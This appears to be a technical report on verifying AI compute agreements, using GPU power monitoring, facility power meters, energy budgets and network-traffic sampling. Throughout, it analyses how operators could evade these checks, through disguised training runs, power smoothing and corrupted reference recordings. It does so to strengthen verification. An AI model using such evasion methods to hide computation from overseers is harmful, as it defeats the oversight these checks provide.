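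An alarm was already on when 47 of the episodes began. Kimpson counted these as caught because the monitor flagged few of the windows between episodes, but he left them out of the median delay. Changing the settings made little difference. He tried rules from two flags in three windows to five in five and, separately, thresholds that aimed to flag between 1% and 10% of declared windows. The monitor caught every episode with every setting, with at most two false alarms during inference and four during idling. But all the episodes used the same kind of disguise, and he tested the hidden run most like inference only on single windows, not in the continuous monitor.

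### What half an hour of inference can prove

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. The monitor raised no alarms in the other 0.475 hours (about 28 minutes), which contained token generation. The test did not include prompt processing.

The 95% upper bound of about 3/*T* assumes that false alarms occur at random. At an average rate of *λ* an hour, the probability of seeing none in *T* hours is *e*<sup>−*λT*</sup>. The bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

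$$e^{-\lambda T}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda=\frac{\ln 20}{T}\approx\frac{3}{0.475\text{ hours}}\approx 6.3\text{ per hour}$$

A monitor that averaged 6.3 false alarms an hour would have had a one-in-twenty chance of raising none during Kimpson's test. This upper bound is approximate because false alarms tend to cluster. Medical researchers use the same calculation, called the rule of three, when no patient in a trial suffers a suspected side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends also asking how thoroughly and for how long the researchers looked for side effects. Adding the idle hours to Kimpson's test would lower the bound to about 0.5 an hour, but only for a chip that sits idle 95% of the time.

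Kimpson's training classifier raised three false alarms in the same 0.475 hours, a measured rate of 6.3 an hour with an upper bound of 16.3. The declared-work check raised none, which is weak evidence that it has a lower false-alarm rate. If both detectors had the same true rate and their alarms were independent, all three alarms would come from the classifier one time in eight.

### How lawful variety breaks a detector

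A longer test would help only if it included the work that causes trouble. Kimpson rebuilt two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier from their published recordings. One version learned from ordinary work alone, and the stricter version also learned from disguised training. He then measured how many of his own windows each version flagged as training:

| Work on the chip | Ordinary version | Stricter version |
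|---|---|---|
| Undisguised training | 100% | 100% |
| Declared token generation | 0% | 0% |
| Declared prompt processing | 2.4% | 100% |
| Hidden run most like inference | 0% | 100% |

The ordinary version missed the hidden run entirely, and the stricter one would have flagged the chip as training whenever it processed a prompt. One likely reason is that a well-disguised run resembles lawful inference, so a classifier trained to flag the disguise may also flag the inference. The rebuilt classifier was 91% accurate on Gargiulo and Kulp's own recordings, compared with 97% for the original, so the original might have performed better here.

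An average false-alarm rate could easily have hidden the problem. Kimpson had decided beforehand that a classifier would pass if it flagged no more than 20% of declared inference. The stricter version flagged 16.7% and passed, because his recordings contained five times as much token generation as prompt processing. On a service that summarises long documents, prompt processing would take up more of the chip's time, and the same classifier could fail.

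Training a classifier on the same chip did not solve the problem either. Kimpson made 300 new recordings with his own chip and coil, following Gargiulo and Kulp's design. The classifier trained on them again flagged all prompt processing and caught only 0.6% of the hidden run. His main classifier, whose training data included labelled examples of his prompt processing, flagged 4% of prompt processing.

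During inference, prompt processing draws 80% to 90% of a GPU's rated power and token generation draws 40% to 60%, according to *From Servers to Sites* (2026). A busy server often does both at once for different customers, so its power draw depends on the mixture. Kimpson recorded the two stages separately, so it is unclear whether his detector would accept an ordinary mixture of them.

A verifier cannot assume that a repeating power pattern means training, because serving can produce one too. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) recorded 405 serving runs and 1,788 fine-tuning runs, in which a finished model is trained further. When a server always handles the same number of requests at once, those requests tend to start together, finish at similar times and give way to the next group. Power then rises and falls at an interval that depends largely on the length of the answers.

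A reference, the set of recordings that defines declared work, might have to cover many such patterns. Wang and colleagues tried nine levels of simultaneous requests, five combinations of prompt and answer length, and three numerical formats for the weights. Recording every combination would take 135 runs for one model on one type of chip, or about 32 hours if each run lasted about 14 minutes, as Kimpson's inference runs did. Many combinations may look alike to the detector, and Scher and Thiergart were optimistic that the variation would be manageable because earlier studies had succeeded in classifying workloads, though not against operators who tried to deceive them. Kimpson did not test how the reference would grow with a longer declaration. *ShadowScope* (2025), a paper on detecting attacks on GPUs, describes checks against trusted recordings as fragile and hard to extend across varied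 workloads.

Permitting some training would complicate detection further. Kimpson's declared work included no training, so any training was unfamiliar to the detector. An agreement that allowed small training runs would have to include them in the reference. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* reports that a detector trained on power traces from Llama training runs recognised the training of Qwen models, a different family, as similar. This could help a verifier confirm that a declared training run was real, but it also suggests that an undeclared run might be hard to tell from a declared one.

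### Loud and silent failure

An incomplete reference can make the monitor fail in two ways. In a loud failure, it raises alarms on declared work, and the verifier can see that something is wrong. In a silent failure, it misses hidden training without raising alarms on declared work. Kimpson produced both by leaving work out of the reference, and compared them with the complete version:

| Reference | Hidden episodes | Alarms during declared inference | Declared idling |
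|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | All 188 caught | 0 | 1 alarm |
| Token generation only | 164 of 188 began during an alarm | 2 | In alarm 99.97% of the time |
| Token generation only, but with idling used to set the threshold | All 188 missed | 0 | 0 alarms |

The loud failure made the monitor useless because an alarm that never stops can't show when training begins, but inspectors would notice it on the first day. The silent failure occurred because the recordings used to set the detector's threshold included idling, while those used to fit the detector did not. The detector therefore gave idling very high scores, which raised the threshold from 0.569 to 0.786, above the scores of hidden training.

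The blind monitor would have stayed silent whether or not the operator was cheating, so its silence was worthless as evidence. It raised no false alarms, while the working monitor raised one, so it would rank higher if false alarms were the only measure. An operator who managed to corrupt the reference could cause a silent failure on purpose.

### Safeguards for the reference

Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the reference recordings and make sure that the chip runs only the declared work. He ran all the jobs himself, so he did not need to do this. For an international agreement, witnessing requires access to the operator's code. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors might have to live on site, with limited communication home, to prevent them from passing on secrets.

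The recordings should also come from several sessions. Kimpson built small references from about four minutes of a single run and tested them on token generation from other days. On average, they flagged 29% of the token generation from other days and 11% of the rest of the run they came from. These references were too small to compare directly with the full one, but a verifier who recorded and tested on the same day would have underestimated the false alarms.

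The verifier can detect a silent failure by running training on the chip as a test and checking that the monitor flags it. In Kimpson's test, the working monitor flagged 100% of undisguised training windows and the blind one 0.17%, so a single test would have exposed the fault. However, a monitor that passes an easy test may still miss disguised training. Kimpson found conditions in which a monitor flagged undisguised training almost every time but missed the hidden run most like inference. Test cases therefore need to resemble the declared work as closely as the violations the verifier is worried about do.

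The rule of three helps estimate how many tests to run. If a monitor catches all 30 independent test cases, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 10%, and 300 successes would lower it to about 1%. The bound applies only to violations like those tested. The verifier should test lawful work the same way, using declared jobs that were not among the detector's examples, because prompt processing caused the worst false alarms in this study.

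### Training or merely undeclared

Inspectors can learn less about what the chip was doing from an alarm raised by the declared-work check than from one raised by the training classifier. During undeclared non-AI work, Kimpson's check was in alarm 99.8% of the time, while his training classifier raised no alarms. The check also flagged every window of a run that performed all the computations of training but discarded the changes to the weights, so no model was trained. Its scores for hidden training, open training and non-AI work overlapped, and a higher score did not mean that training was more likely.

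The check therefore suits an agreement that requires operators to declare everything they run, so that even a harmless physics simulation is a breach if undeclared. Suppose that of 1,000 chip-weeks, one hides training and 20 include a job that somebody forgot to declare. If the monitor detects all 21 but also raises five false alarms on declared work, 81% of its 26 alarms would correctly indicate undeclared work but only 4% would involve hidden training, so governments that treated every correct alarm as evidence of secret training would usually be wrong.

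Scher and Thiergart propose that when a chip's activity matches no approved recording, inspectors review the code and decide whether the operator has broken the agreement or the approved recordings need updating. Each false alarm could therefore expose commercial or military secrets. Each new type of lawful job could do the same, because inspectors would need access to the code again to record the job. The equipment would also burden a large cluster. Kimpson did not test whether one coil could monitor several GPUs at once, and if it cannot, 100,000 GPUs would need 100,000 coils.

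## Data-centre power meters: detecting training and bounding total computation

A verifier could clamp one meter to the cable that feeds the whole building and seal it against tampering, instead of fitting a coil to every GPU. The meter would record only the building's total power, perhaps ten times a second, or about a millionth of the rate at which Gargiulo and Kulp sampled a single GPU. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests whether such a coarse signal can still reveal a large training run. A companion paper, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), calculates how much undeclared computing the total energy a chip consumed could have supported.

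### The rhythm of training

When thousands of chips train one model, each chip processes its own share of the data, then all of them exchange results before the next step. The chips draw close to their maximum power while they compute and much less while they exchange results. An H100's power draw can fall by 80% within milliseconds, according to *EasyRider* (2026), which describes a power supply designed to absorb such swings. Because the chips pause together, the whole building's power draw rises and falls with each step, about once a second.

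Inference usually has no such rhythm. On a busy server, new requests join and finished ones leave at every step, so the power fluctuates irregularly. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) draws the same contrast between training and inference for a whole facility.

Kimpson and colleagues had no recordings from a real data centre, so they simulated one. They took their model of training from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025), which developed it to study whether these swings could destabilise an electricity grid. In that model, a training run goes through 0.5 to 1.5 cycles a second, and power drops by about 30% during each exchange. Ko and Zhu did not model inference, so Kimpson and colleagues wrote that part themselves.

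In the simulated building, one main job accounts for 90% of the AI equipment's peak power. The main job is training in the violating case and inference in the compliant case. Eight small training and fine-tuning jobs share the other 10% in both cases, so the detector has to find one large training run among small, permitted ones.

### Tracking a drifting frequency

The detector scores five-minute windows. It cuts each window into 36 overlapping stretches of 16 seconds and measures how strongly the power varies at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. A perfectly regular training run would stand out at the same frequency in every stretch, but real runs drift because every chip waits for the slowest one. An overheating chip or a congested network link can therefore slow the whole job for seconds to hours.

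To follow the drift, the detector looks for the best path through the 36 stretches, choosing one frequency in each. It uses the Viterbi algorithm, which physicists have also used to search for gravitational waves. A path earns points for passing through strong frequencies and loses points for jumping between them. Write *L<sub>j</sub>*(*k*) for the logarithm of the power at frequency *k* in stretch *j*, relative to the median across all 23 frequencies. The score of the window is then

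$$V=\frac{1}{36}\max_{k_1,\dots,k_{36}}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{36}L_j(k_j)-\sum_{j=2}^{36}\left|k_j-k_{j-1}\right|\right]$$

A training run scores high because the path can bend to follow the drifting frequency. Inference also produces random peaks, but they jump around, so a path that followed them would lose more in penalties than it gained.

Every window has a best path, even if it contains no training, so the score needs a threshold. Kimpson and colleagues simulated 200 compliant windows and set the threshold so that only two exceeded it, a false-alarm rate of 1% per window. The threshold was about 0.91, which corresponds to power along the path of roughly 2.5 times the median after the penalties. Because 200 windows is a small sample, the true false-alarm rate at a threshold set this way could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 3.6% per window.

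With that threshold, the tracker detected every training window when the frequency drifted moderately and 96% of them at the largest drift tested. A simpler test that looks for a peak at one fixed frequency detected 98% of training windows when the frequency did not drift, 59% when it drifted slightly, and 23% when it drifted moderately.

The researchers also approximated the Neyman-Pearson optimal detector, which uses the typical frequency patterns of both training and compliant work. It detected every training window. A verifier would not know these patterns for a real facility. The tracker does not need them, and its detection rate is at most four percentage points lower.

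### The minimum meter

The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaging the power over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33%. It fell to 32% when each reading averaged over a full second, even at 20 readings a second, because each average then covered about one whole cycle and the rise and fall in power cancelled out. A meter that filters out fast changes before sampling would need about 3.4 readings a second.

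Existing equipment may not meet even these modest requirements. Meta manages the power of a 150-megawatt cluster with readings taken every one to three seconds, according to Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*. Better recorders may be installed anyway, to keep the grid reliable. In May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the reliability of the continent's grid, urged transmission companies to install continuous recorders at large computing sites. In the same alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), NERC also asks grid planners to record what each site is used for, such as training, inference or cryptocurrency mining. Neither step is mandatory, and NERC leaves the sampling rate to be decided site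 by site.

### One per cent of 288 windows

A day contains 288 five-minute windows. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per window, a compliant facility would set off an average of 2.9 false alarms a day. If windows were independent, the probability of at least one would be

$$1-0.99^{288}\approx 94\%$$

A verifier who treated any flagged window as an alarm would therefore suspect nearly every compliant facility every day. Even if the monitor always detected a training facility, a violating facility would be only 1.06 times as likely as a compliant one to have at least one alarm in a day, so a day with an alarm would be almost no evidence of a violation. Across the 335 to 1,325 data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, there would be roughly 1,000 to 3,800 false alarms a day.

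Raising the threshold for single windows is not a good solution. To keep the chance of a false alarm at 0.1% per facility per day, the false-alarm rate per window would have to fall to about 3.5 in a million. A threshold that strict would ignore windows that look only somewhat suspicious, and a disguised run may produce only such windows.

### Accumulating evidence with e-values

Kimpson and colleagues instead combine the windows in a sequential test, which updates its evidence after every window and can raise an alarm at any time. It begins by comparing the new window's score with the scores of 5,000 simulated compliant windows. The p-value is roughly the share of compliant windows that scored at least as high:

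$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of compliant windows scoring at least as high}}{5{,}001}$$

The test then converts the p-value into an e-value, a number that measures evidence against compliance:

$$e=\frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}}$$

| Compliant windows that scored at least as high | p-value | e-value |
|---|---|---|
| None of 5,000 | 0.0002 | 35 |
| 49 | 0.01 | 5 |
| 1,249 | 0.25 | 1 |
| All 5,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

Finally, the test multiplies the e-values together as they arrive and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. Two windows that score higher than every compliant example are enough (35.4 × 35.4 is about 1,250), so a blatant training run can trigger an alarm in ten minutes. Five consecutive windows with a p-value of 0.01 each would also trigger one.

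The guarantee against false alarms works like a fair bet. If the operator is complying, every p-value between 0 and 1 is about equally likely, and the average e-value is

$$\int_0^1\frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}}\,dp=1$$

The running product is then like the fortune of a gambler who starts with one dollar and stakes all of it on a fair game in every round. If the gambler had more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever reaching 1,000 dollars, always stopping there would leave them with more than one dollar on average, which is impossible in a fair game. A compliant facility therefore has at most a 0.1% chance of ever triggering an alarm, however long the verifier watches. The mathematician Jean Ville proved the general result in 1939.

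In 2,000 simulated day-long runs without a violation, the test raised three false alarms, or 0.15% per run. The 95% interval, 0.05% to 0.44%, is consistent with the guarantee. The researchers also tried counting how many windows crossed the 1% threshold over a fixed period. That rule produced two false alarms in a day but caught fewer violations, and the verifier had to choose the observation time in advance.

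### Disguised runs over a full day

Kimpson and colleagues tried eight ways of disguising a training run, across 46 settings. At 43 of those settings, the tracker still detected at least 95% of windows. The most effective disguise, which they added later, hid 73% of windows, but the sequential test still detected 44% of such runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Another disguise hid 55% of windows, and the test detected all of those runs within six hours.

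The disguise worked much better on some runs than on others. In 15 of the 200 runs, the tracker flagged no more than 2% of windows, close to the 1% expected from a compliant facility. Of the 13% of runs that went undetected for the whole day, 25 would never have been caught by this test, because the evidence against them did not grow on average. Extending the recording to a month would therefore not help much against an operator whose disguise happens to suit its run.

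Even so, the test is far more useful than judging windows one at a time. If one of 1,000 facilities used this disguise to hide a run, a day of monitoring would produce an expected 0.87 true alarms and about one false alarm, for a precision of 47%. At the measured false-alarm rate of 0.15%, precision would be 37%. Raising an alarm whenever any single window was flagged would flag about 940 compliant facilities.

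The day-long tests began when the training began, but a real verifier would not know when to start. While a facility complies, the running product typically shrinks by almost a fifth with each window, to around 10<sup>−24</sup> after a day. If a training run started then, its evidence would first have to reverse this decline. Strong evidence would take about 90 minutes to do so after a day of compliance and about 39 hours after a month, but a well-disguised run could take far longer.

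The guarantee of a 0.1% false-alarm rate "however long the verifier watches" applies only to a test that never restarts. If the verifier starts a fresh test each day, each one brings a new 0.1% chance of a false alarm. Over a year, that adds up to a 31% chance per facility, or between about 120 and 480 false alarms across all the data centres above 10 megawatts.

### The computing cost of disguise

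Some disguises slowed training severely. One hid at most 24% of windows and made training on the same amount of text take 159% longer. The most effective disguise is not expected to slow the chips, but the model learned less from each operation. Training with this disguise took 93% more computation to reach the same quality as ordinary training, or 81% more after the researchers retuned the training settings. The disguise that hid 55% of windows needed 267% more.

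An operator using the best disguise would therefore need about 1.8 to 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP to get the result of a 10^24 FLOP run. On 1,000 H100s, the run would take nearly two months instead of one. Such an increase would be a serious disadvantage for a company in a race, but it is within the doubling that Scher and Thiergart thought a determined state might accept.

The estimate comes from training a 30-million-parameter language model on a single Nvidia A100 chip. That model is thousands of times smaller than the 70-billion-parameter models in Rahman and Tajdari's tests, and nobody has measured the penalty at a larger scale. An operator might also find a disguise with a smaller penalty, since the search covered only a limited set of disguises. A better detector would help only a little. A version of the tracker that uses all possible paths instead of only the best one raised detection of the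 hardest disguise from 28% to 36% of windows.

### Lawful loads that look like training

The tracker responds to a regular rhythm, and training is not the only source of one. In a separate experiment, Kimpson and colleagues tested three classifiers. Two combined the tracker's score with other measurements of the power trace, and the third was a random forest that used the shape of the trace. All three classifiers separated training from ordinary inference perfectly. The researchers then simulated five loads that train no model:

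- a program that performs every calculation of training and then throws away the result
- a program that calculates how the weights should change but never changes them
- a repetitive computing job unrelated to AI
- a power controller that switches up and down at regular intervals
- an inference service that receives its requests in regular bursts

All three classifiers flagged each of the five loads as training in at least 97% of windows, even though their thresholds allowed a false-alarm rate of only 1% on ordinary inference. More data or a better algorithm cannot fully solve this, because if a lawful load and a training run produce the same power trace, any detector that sees only the trace must flag both equally often.

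The first two loads are unlikely on an honest operator's machines, but the others could well occur. Some of the inference servers that Wang and colleagues recorded had a regular power cycle. Servers that only process prompts, or that work through a large batch of documents overnight, may also have one. Kimpson and colleagues found that power management on a real A100 produced a power cycle that repeated 0.31 to 0.45 times a second whenever the load varied. This effect should matter less in a large cluster because the controllers on separate chips are not synchronised. Their combined power swing grows with the square root of the number of chips, while the swing from a training run grows in proportion to the number.

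The sequential test does not prevent false alarms from lawful loads with a training-like rhythm, because its guarantee holds only if a compliant facility's windows resemble the 5,000 simulated ones and are independent of each other. A rhythmic load could score above all 5,000 in one window after another and trigger an alarm within ten minutes. If ten of 1,000 facilities ran such loads and one ran disguised training, the ten would all trigger alarms, and precision would fall from 47% to about 7%.

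Gravitational-wave observatories have a similar problem with their own instruments, so they keep a catalogue of known interfering frequencies to ignore. A verifier could do the same for each facility, but it would first need access to study the hardware, and it would miss any sign of training at the frequencies it ignored.

Permitted training causes the same confusion. Small training jobs in the background did not disrupt the tracker because they used little of the power, but an agreement might allow a mid-sized run that dominates a small facility. The rhythm would be just as clear, but the verifier could not tell from it whether the run was above the legal limit.

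### Power smoothing

Operators have good reasons, unrelated to concealment, to remove the rhythm. Swings of tens of megawatts can damage generators and destabilise a grid. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) lists "significant oscillations" from large computing loads among the reasons for its May alert. Grid companies can also require a site to limit the size and frequency of its power swings as a condition of connection, as *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) describes.

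Some data centres already smooth their power draw. Meta's cluster of 83,000 GPUs runs software that evens out the chips' power draw during training. Ardestani and colleagues report that it "completely mitigated" the pulses from training and slowed the work by less than 3%. Oracle has deployed software for the same purpose on existing machines, according to its paper *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes*. Hardware can also smooth power without changing the software, and the power supply described in *EasyRider* spreads a millisecond swing over thirty seconds or more. For *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI*, Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026) built a prototype that buffers up to 10 kilowatts with $3,500 of parts. At that price, the parts for 100 megawatts would cost about $35 million.

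These figures undermine the conclusion that hiding a run from a power meter adds a large overhead. The best disguise in the simulations required at least 81% more computation and still failed most of the time, while Meta removed the visible pulses with less than 3% overhead. An operator could install the same software openly, and the verifier could not treat it as suspicious if most compliant operators had it too.

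Kimpson and colleagues tested filters that partially smooth the load, but did not simulate equipment that flattens it completely. Removing half the signal near the training frequency made almost no difference to detection, but removing 90% to 100% cut the detection rate to between 45% and 63% in the worst cases. To counter energy storage, they suggest adding a second meter between the store and the chips, or on the store itself, which has to charge and discharge at the rhythm of the training. This works for a large battery at the edge of the building, but if the storage is inside the racks, the meters have to be there too, and the advantage of a single meter is lost. With software like Meta's, there is nowhere to put the second meter, because the power is already smooth when it reaches the chips.

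An agreement could require operators to switch smoothing off during inspections, but the grid company might not allow it. The agreement could also require operators to record when and why they use smoothing, since inference needs it less than training does. Nobody has tested how much inspectors could learn from such a record.

### How far to trust the simulation

The rhythm is well documented. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, includes power readings from a large training job on H100s. The swings were concentrated between 0.2 and 3 cycles a second, a wider range than the 0.3 to 1.7 that the tracker searches, and the paper reports that some jobs pause only at intervals of tens of seconds. A verifier would have to widen the search, which would give random peaks more chances to look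 like training. But the paper also found that power during an exchange can fall nearly to idle, which would be easier to detect than the 30% drop in the simulation.

The false-alarm rate has much weaker support. It depends on how compliant facilities behave, and Kimpson and colleagues have not checked their model of inference against any measured trace. They made the simulated inference fluctuate strongly to make it hard to tell from training, but the five control loads show that the kind of fluctuation matters more than the amount. A verifier would need to record the power draw of real facilities known to be free of large training runs, set the threshold from those recordings, and repeat the work at each site.

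### An energy budget for declared work

The companion paper avoids the question of what a chip is running and asks how much. The operator declares a number of operations, and the verifier checks whether the energy the chip used is consistent with that number. Each operation costs some energy, and the chip also uses energy on overhead, such as leakage and cooling. For a run with no hidden work,

$$E = r\,C_{\text{declared}} + E_0$$

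where *E* is the total energy, *C*<sub>declared</sub> the number of declared operations, *r* the average energy per operation and *E*<sub>0</sub> the overhead.

The difficulty is that *r* varies. Kimpson and colleagues measured 60 combinations of number format, data and memory use on an A100, and found that energy per operation varied by a factor of about 25. Most of the variation came from the number format, meaning how many bits the chip uses for each number. They therefore assume that the verifier can confirm the format by other means. For 16-bit numbers, energy per operation ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). The overhead ranged from 59.8 to 101.0 watts.

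The alarm threshold is the most energy that an honest run could use, with every declared operation at the top of its range and the overhead at its maximum:

$$E_{\text{threshold}} = r_{\text{high}}\,C_{\text{declared}} + E_{0,\text{high}}$$

No honest run within the measured ranges can cross this threshold, so the false-alarm rate is zero per window, per run or per year. Every alarm would be real, and the verifier would not need to estimate how common violations are. However, a cheating operator can hide any computation that fits under the threshold.

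### The price in hidden computation

The operator can hide the most when the declared work and the overhead use as little energy as possible, leaving the largest gap below the threshold. Dividing the gap by the lowest energy cost of a hidden operation gives the energy limit on hidden work:

$$C_{\text{hidden}} \le \frac{(r_{\text{high}}-r_{\text{low}})\,C_{\text{declared}}+(E_{0,\text{high}}-E_{0,\text{low}})}{r_{\text{hidden}}}$$

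Suppose the declared work uses 42% of an A100's capacity of 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or about 131 trillion. An honest run could draw as much as 388 watts on average, with 287 going to the declared work and 101 to overhead. The same work could draw as little as 204 watts. A reading of 388 watts therefore can't rule out 184 watts of hidden computing. The least energy the researchers measured for a hidden operation was 0.51 picojoules. At that rate, 184 watts is enough for 361 trillion operations a second, or 1.16 times the chip's stated capacity.

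The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free, which here is 58% of the total. The chip can process 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so hidden 8-bit work in that time can reach 2 × 0.58 = 1.16 times the declared capacity. This is the worst case because the energy and time limits allow the same amount of hidden work. Less declared work would shrink the energy gap, while more would leave less free time, and none if it fully occupied the chip.

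In this worst case, the hidden work would be nearly three times the declared work. This is a loose upper bound on what a cheater could hide. It assumes that the declared work, the overhead and the hidden operations can all use as little energy as possible at the same time, and the hidden operations that used the least energy were multiplications of zeros, which compute nothing useful.

To test how much computing could be hidden in practice, Kimpson and colleagues built pairs of runs with the same declared work and almost the same energy use, one honest and one with extra computing. In their largest success, they hid 0.41 times the chip's declared capacity beside declared work that took up only 0.22. The formula allows 0.72 at that level of use. Under these conditions, the most an operator could hide therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16. A verifier with only this test might miss a hidden workload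 almost twice the size of the declared one.

### Narrowing the budget

More knowledge about the declared work, or stronger assumptions about the hidden work, would shrink the gap. Each row in the table adds a condition to those above it:

| Added condition | Most hidden work, as a multiple of declared capacity |
|---|---|
| The verifier confirms the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| Inspectors re-run the declared work and measure its energy, with the original clock speed, voltage and memory use known | 0.34 |
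| Hidden operations cost at least as much energy as those in two tested language-model computations | 0.071 |
| The chip stays warm and loaded throughout | 0.059 |

The second row requires the verifier to know the clock speed of the operator's chips, because a chip that runs at a different clock speed usually runs at a different voltage too, which changes the energy of every operation. A power meter can't show the clock speed, and none of the proposed ways to observe it or hold it constant is ready for use yet. Without that information, re-running the work leaves the bound at about 1. The row also assumes that the inspectors' chips closely match the operator's. Four A100s agreed to within 2% to 3%, but with chips from another manufacturer the bound might be about 0.54 instead of 0.34.

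The third row lowers the bound most because it assumes that the cheater's hidden operations use at least as much energy as those of a real language model. The researchers ran part of such a model on real text and found that each operation used at least 2.53 picojoules, about five times as much as the least energy-intensive hidden operation. This is a reasonable minimum for an operator running that kind of model in that way, but it is not a physical minimum for useful computing. An operator who found a more efficient method could hide more computation without the verifier knowing. A more modest assumption, that the hidden work uses 16-bit numbers, lowers the bound only from 1.16 to 0.66.

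Even a bound of 0.059 can leave room for a lot of hidden computing in a large facility. If the bound for one chip applied equally to each of 10,000 A100s, the operator could hide about 1.8 × 10^17 operations a second and reach 10^24 operations in about two months. With a bound of 1.16, it would take just over three days. These are counts of hardware operations at full speed, so useful training would take longer. The researchers have not worked out the bound for a whole facility, where an operator could also choose how to divide the declared work among the chips.

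### When honest work exceeds the honest maximum

The promise of no false alarms depends on the measured ranges, which come from one model of chip in one cluster. The researchers could not control the chip's clock speed. An honest job that used more energy than any tested combination would cross the threshold and look like a violation. A meter outside the chip would also record power-conversion losses and changes in cooling, which the chip's own energy counter does not include.

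A cautious verifier would widen the ranges to avoid false alarms, but each extra watt of allowance makes it easier to hide a violation. With the declared work fixed, an extra 10 watts per chip would allow hidden work equal to another 6% of declared capacity, as long as the chip had time to do it.

Power smoothing is less of a threat to this method than to the tracker, because a battery that flattens power draw does not reduce the total energy used. But smoothing can make honest work use more energy. In a simulation by Choukse and colleagues, a smoothing feature built into Nvidia's chips increased the energy use of a training job by 10.5%. Raising the example's 388-watt threshold by the same percentage would add 41 watts, about as much as the whole uncertainty in the overhead.

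The energy test is also valid only if the declared work ran. An operator who skipped that work could use the entire energy budget for something else and stay below the threshold. To rule that out, the verifier needs evidence of what the chips computed, such as a record of the data that went in and out.

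## Network traffic: sampled records and imperfect replays

A verifier can check that the declared work ran by recording the data that enters and leaves a data centre and later testing whether the declared model turns those inputs into those outputs. Network taps record the data by copying the signals on a cable without interrupting them. On optical fibre, a tap can be a splitter that diverts part of the light.

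A tap at the edge of a data centre records traffic between the facility and the outside world, such as customers' requests, a model's answers, and any weights that someone sends out. A tap between servers records the numbers that chips pass to each other while they work on the same model, so it captures pieces of the computation itself. Designs for taps between chips are less developed than designs for the edge. Baker and colleagues include them among six possible layers of verification, but list as unsolved the basic problem of confirming from this traffic that a cluster ran only the work its operator claimed.

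### Fingerprints of all traffic

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a gateway that all traffic in or out of the data centre must pass through. The gateway computes a hash of the traffic, which is a short string. The same data always gives the same hash, any change to the data gives a different one, and nobody can recover the data from the hash. The verifier receives only the hashes, while the operator keeps the original data.

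Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and demands the data they were computed from. The operator sends the requests, the answers and the model's settings to a secure facility. The facility confirms that they match the hashes and reruns the model to see whether it gives the recorded answers. The verifier learns the result without reading the customers' messages. Because the verifier already holds the hashes, the operator cannot rewrite a record after learning that it has been chosen.

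Under deliberately wasteful assumptions, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator with 100,000 GPUs answering requests at full speed would have to store 1,260 petabytes of data a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The researchers have not yet built the gateway.

### How many records to check

Suppose a share *p* of the records is false, meaning that the declared model did not produce the recorded answer. A randomly chosen record is genuine with probability 1 − *p*. If the verifier chooses *k* records independently, all of them are genuine with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, so the probability of finding at least one false record is

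$$P = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If 0.1% of records are false, 3,200 random checks will find at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.999<sup>3,200</sup>, or 96%. This probability does not depend on the total number of records, so 3,200 checks work as well for a billion records as for a million. But the operator must not be able to predict which records will be checked, or it could put its false records where the verifier will not look.

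These checks require little compute. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) estimates that rerunning 3,200 exchanges of 6,000 tokens each on a large model would take about 3.8 × 10^18 operations. A single H100 could do that in under three hours.

The formula uses the share of records that are false, but a verifier may care more about how much data those records carry. The data centre in the storage estimate sends out about 3,500 terabytes a day. An operator who smuggled out a one-terabyte model in a day, disguised as answers to customers, would falsify only about 0.03% of that. If records are of equal size and every false one fails its replay, a verifier making 3,200 checks would have about a 60% chance of catching the operator. Spreading the transfer over a month would not change this chance if the verifier made 3,200 checks every day, because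 the share of false records would fall by the same factor as the total number of checks rose. To raise the chance to 96%, the verifier would need about 11,000 checks a day.

### When an honest record fails

The same formula gives the risk of a false alarm. If one honest record in 10,000 fails its replay, the probability that at least one of 3,200 checks fails is 1 − 0.9999<sup>3,200</sup>, or 27%. A verifier who checked 3,200 records a day and treated any mismatch as an alarm would suspect a compliant operator on about 100 days a year.

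The verifier can instead count mismatches and raise an alarm only when they reach some number *c*. If mismatches are independent and the expected number is *m*, then

$$P(\text{alarm})\approx 1-e^{-m}\sum_{i=0}^{c-1}\frac{m^i}{i!}$$

With 3,200 checks, *m* is 0.32 for a compliant operator and 3.52 for one that falsifies 0.1% of its records. The last column of the table shows the result of the precision formula for a group of 1,000 facilities, one of which is cheating in this way.

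| Checks | Mismatches needed for an alarm | False-alarm rate per round of checks | Detection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,200 | 1 | 27% | 97% | 0.4% |
| 3,200 | 2 | 4% | 87% | 2% |
| 3,200 | 3 | 0.4% | 68% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 6 | 0.06% | 96% | 62% |

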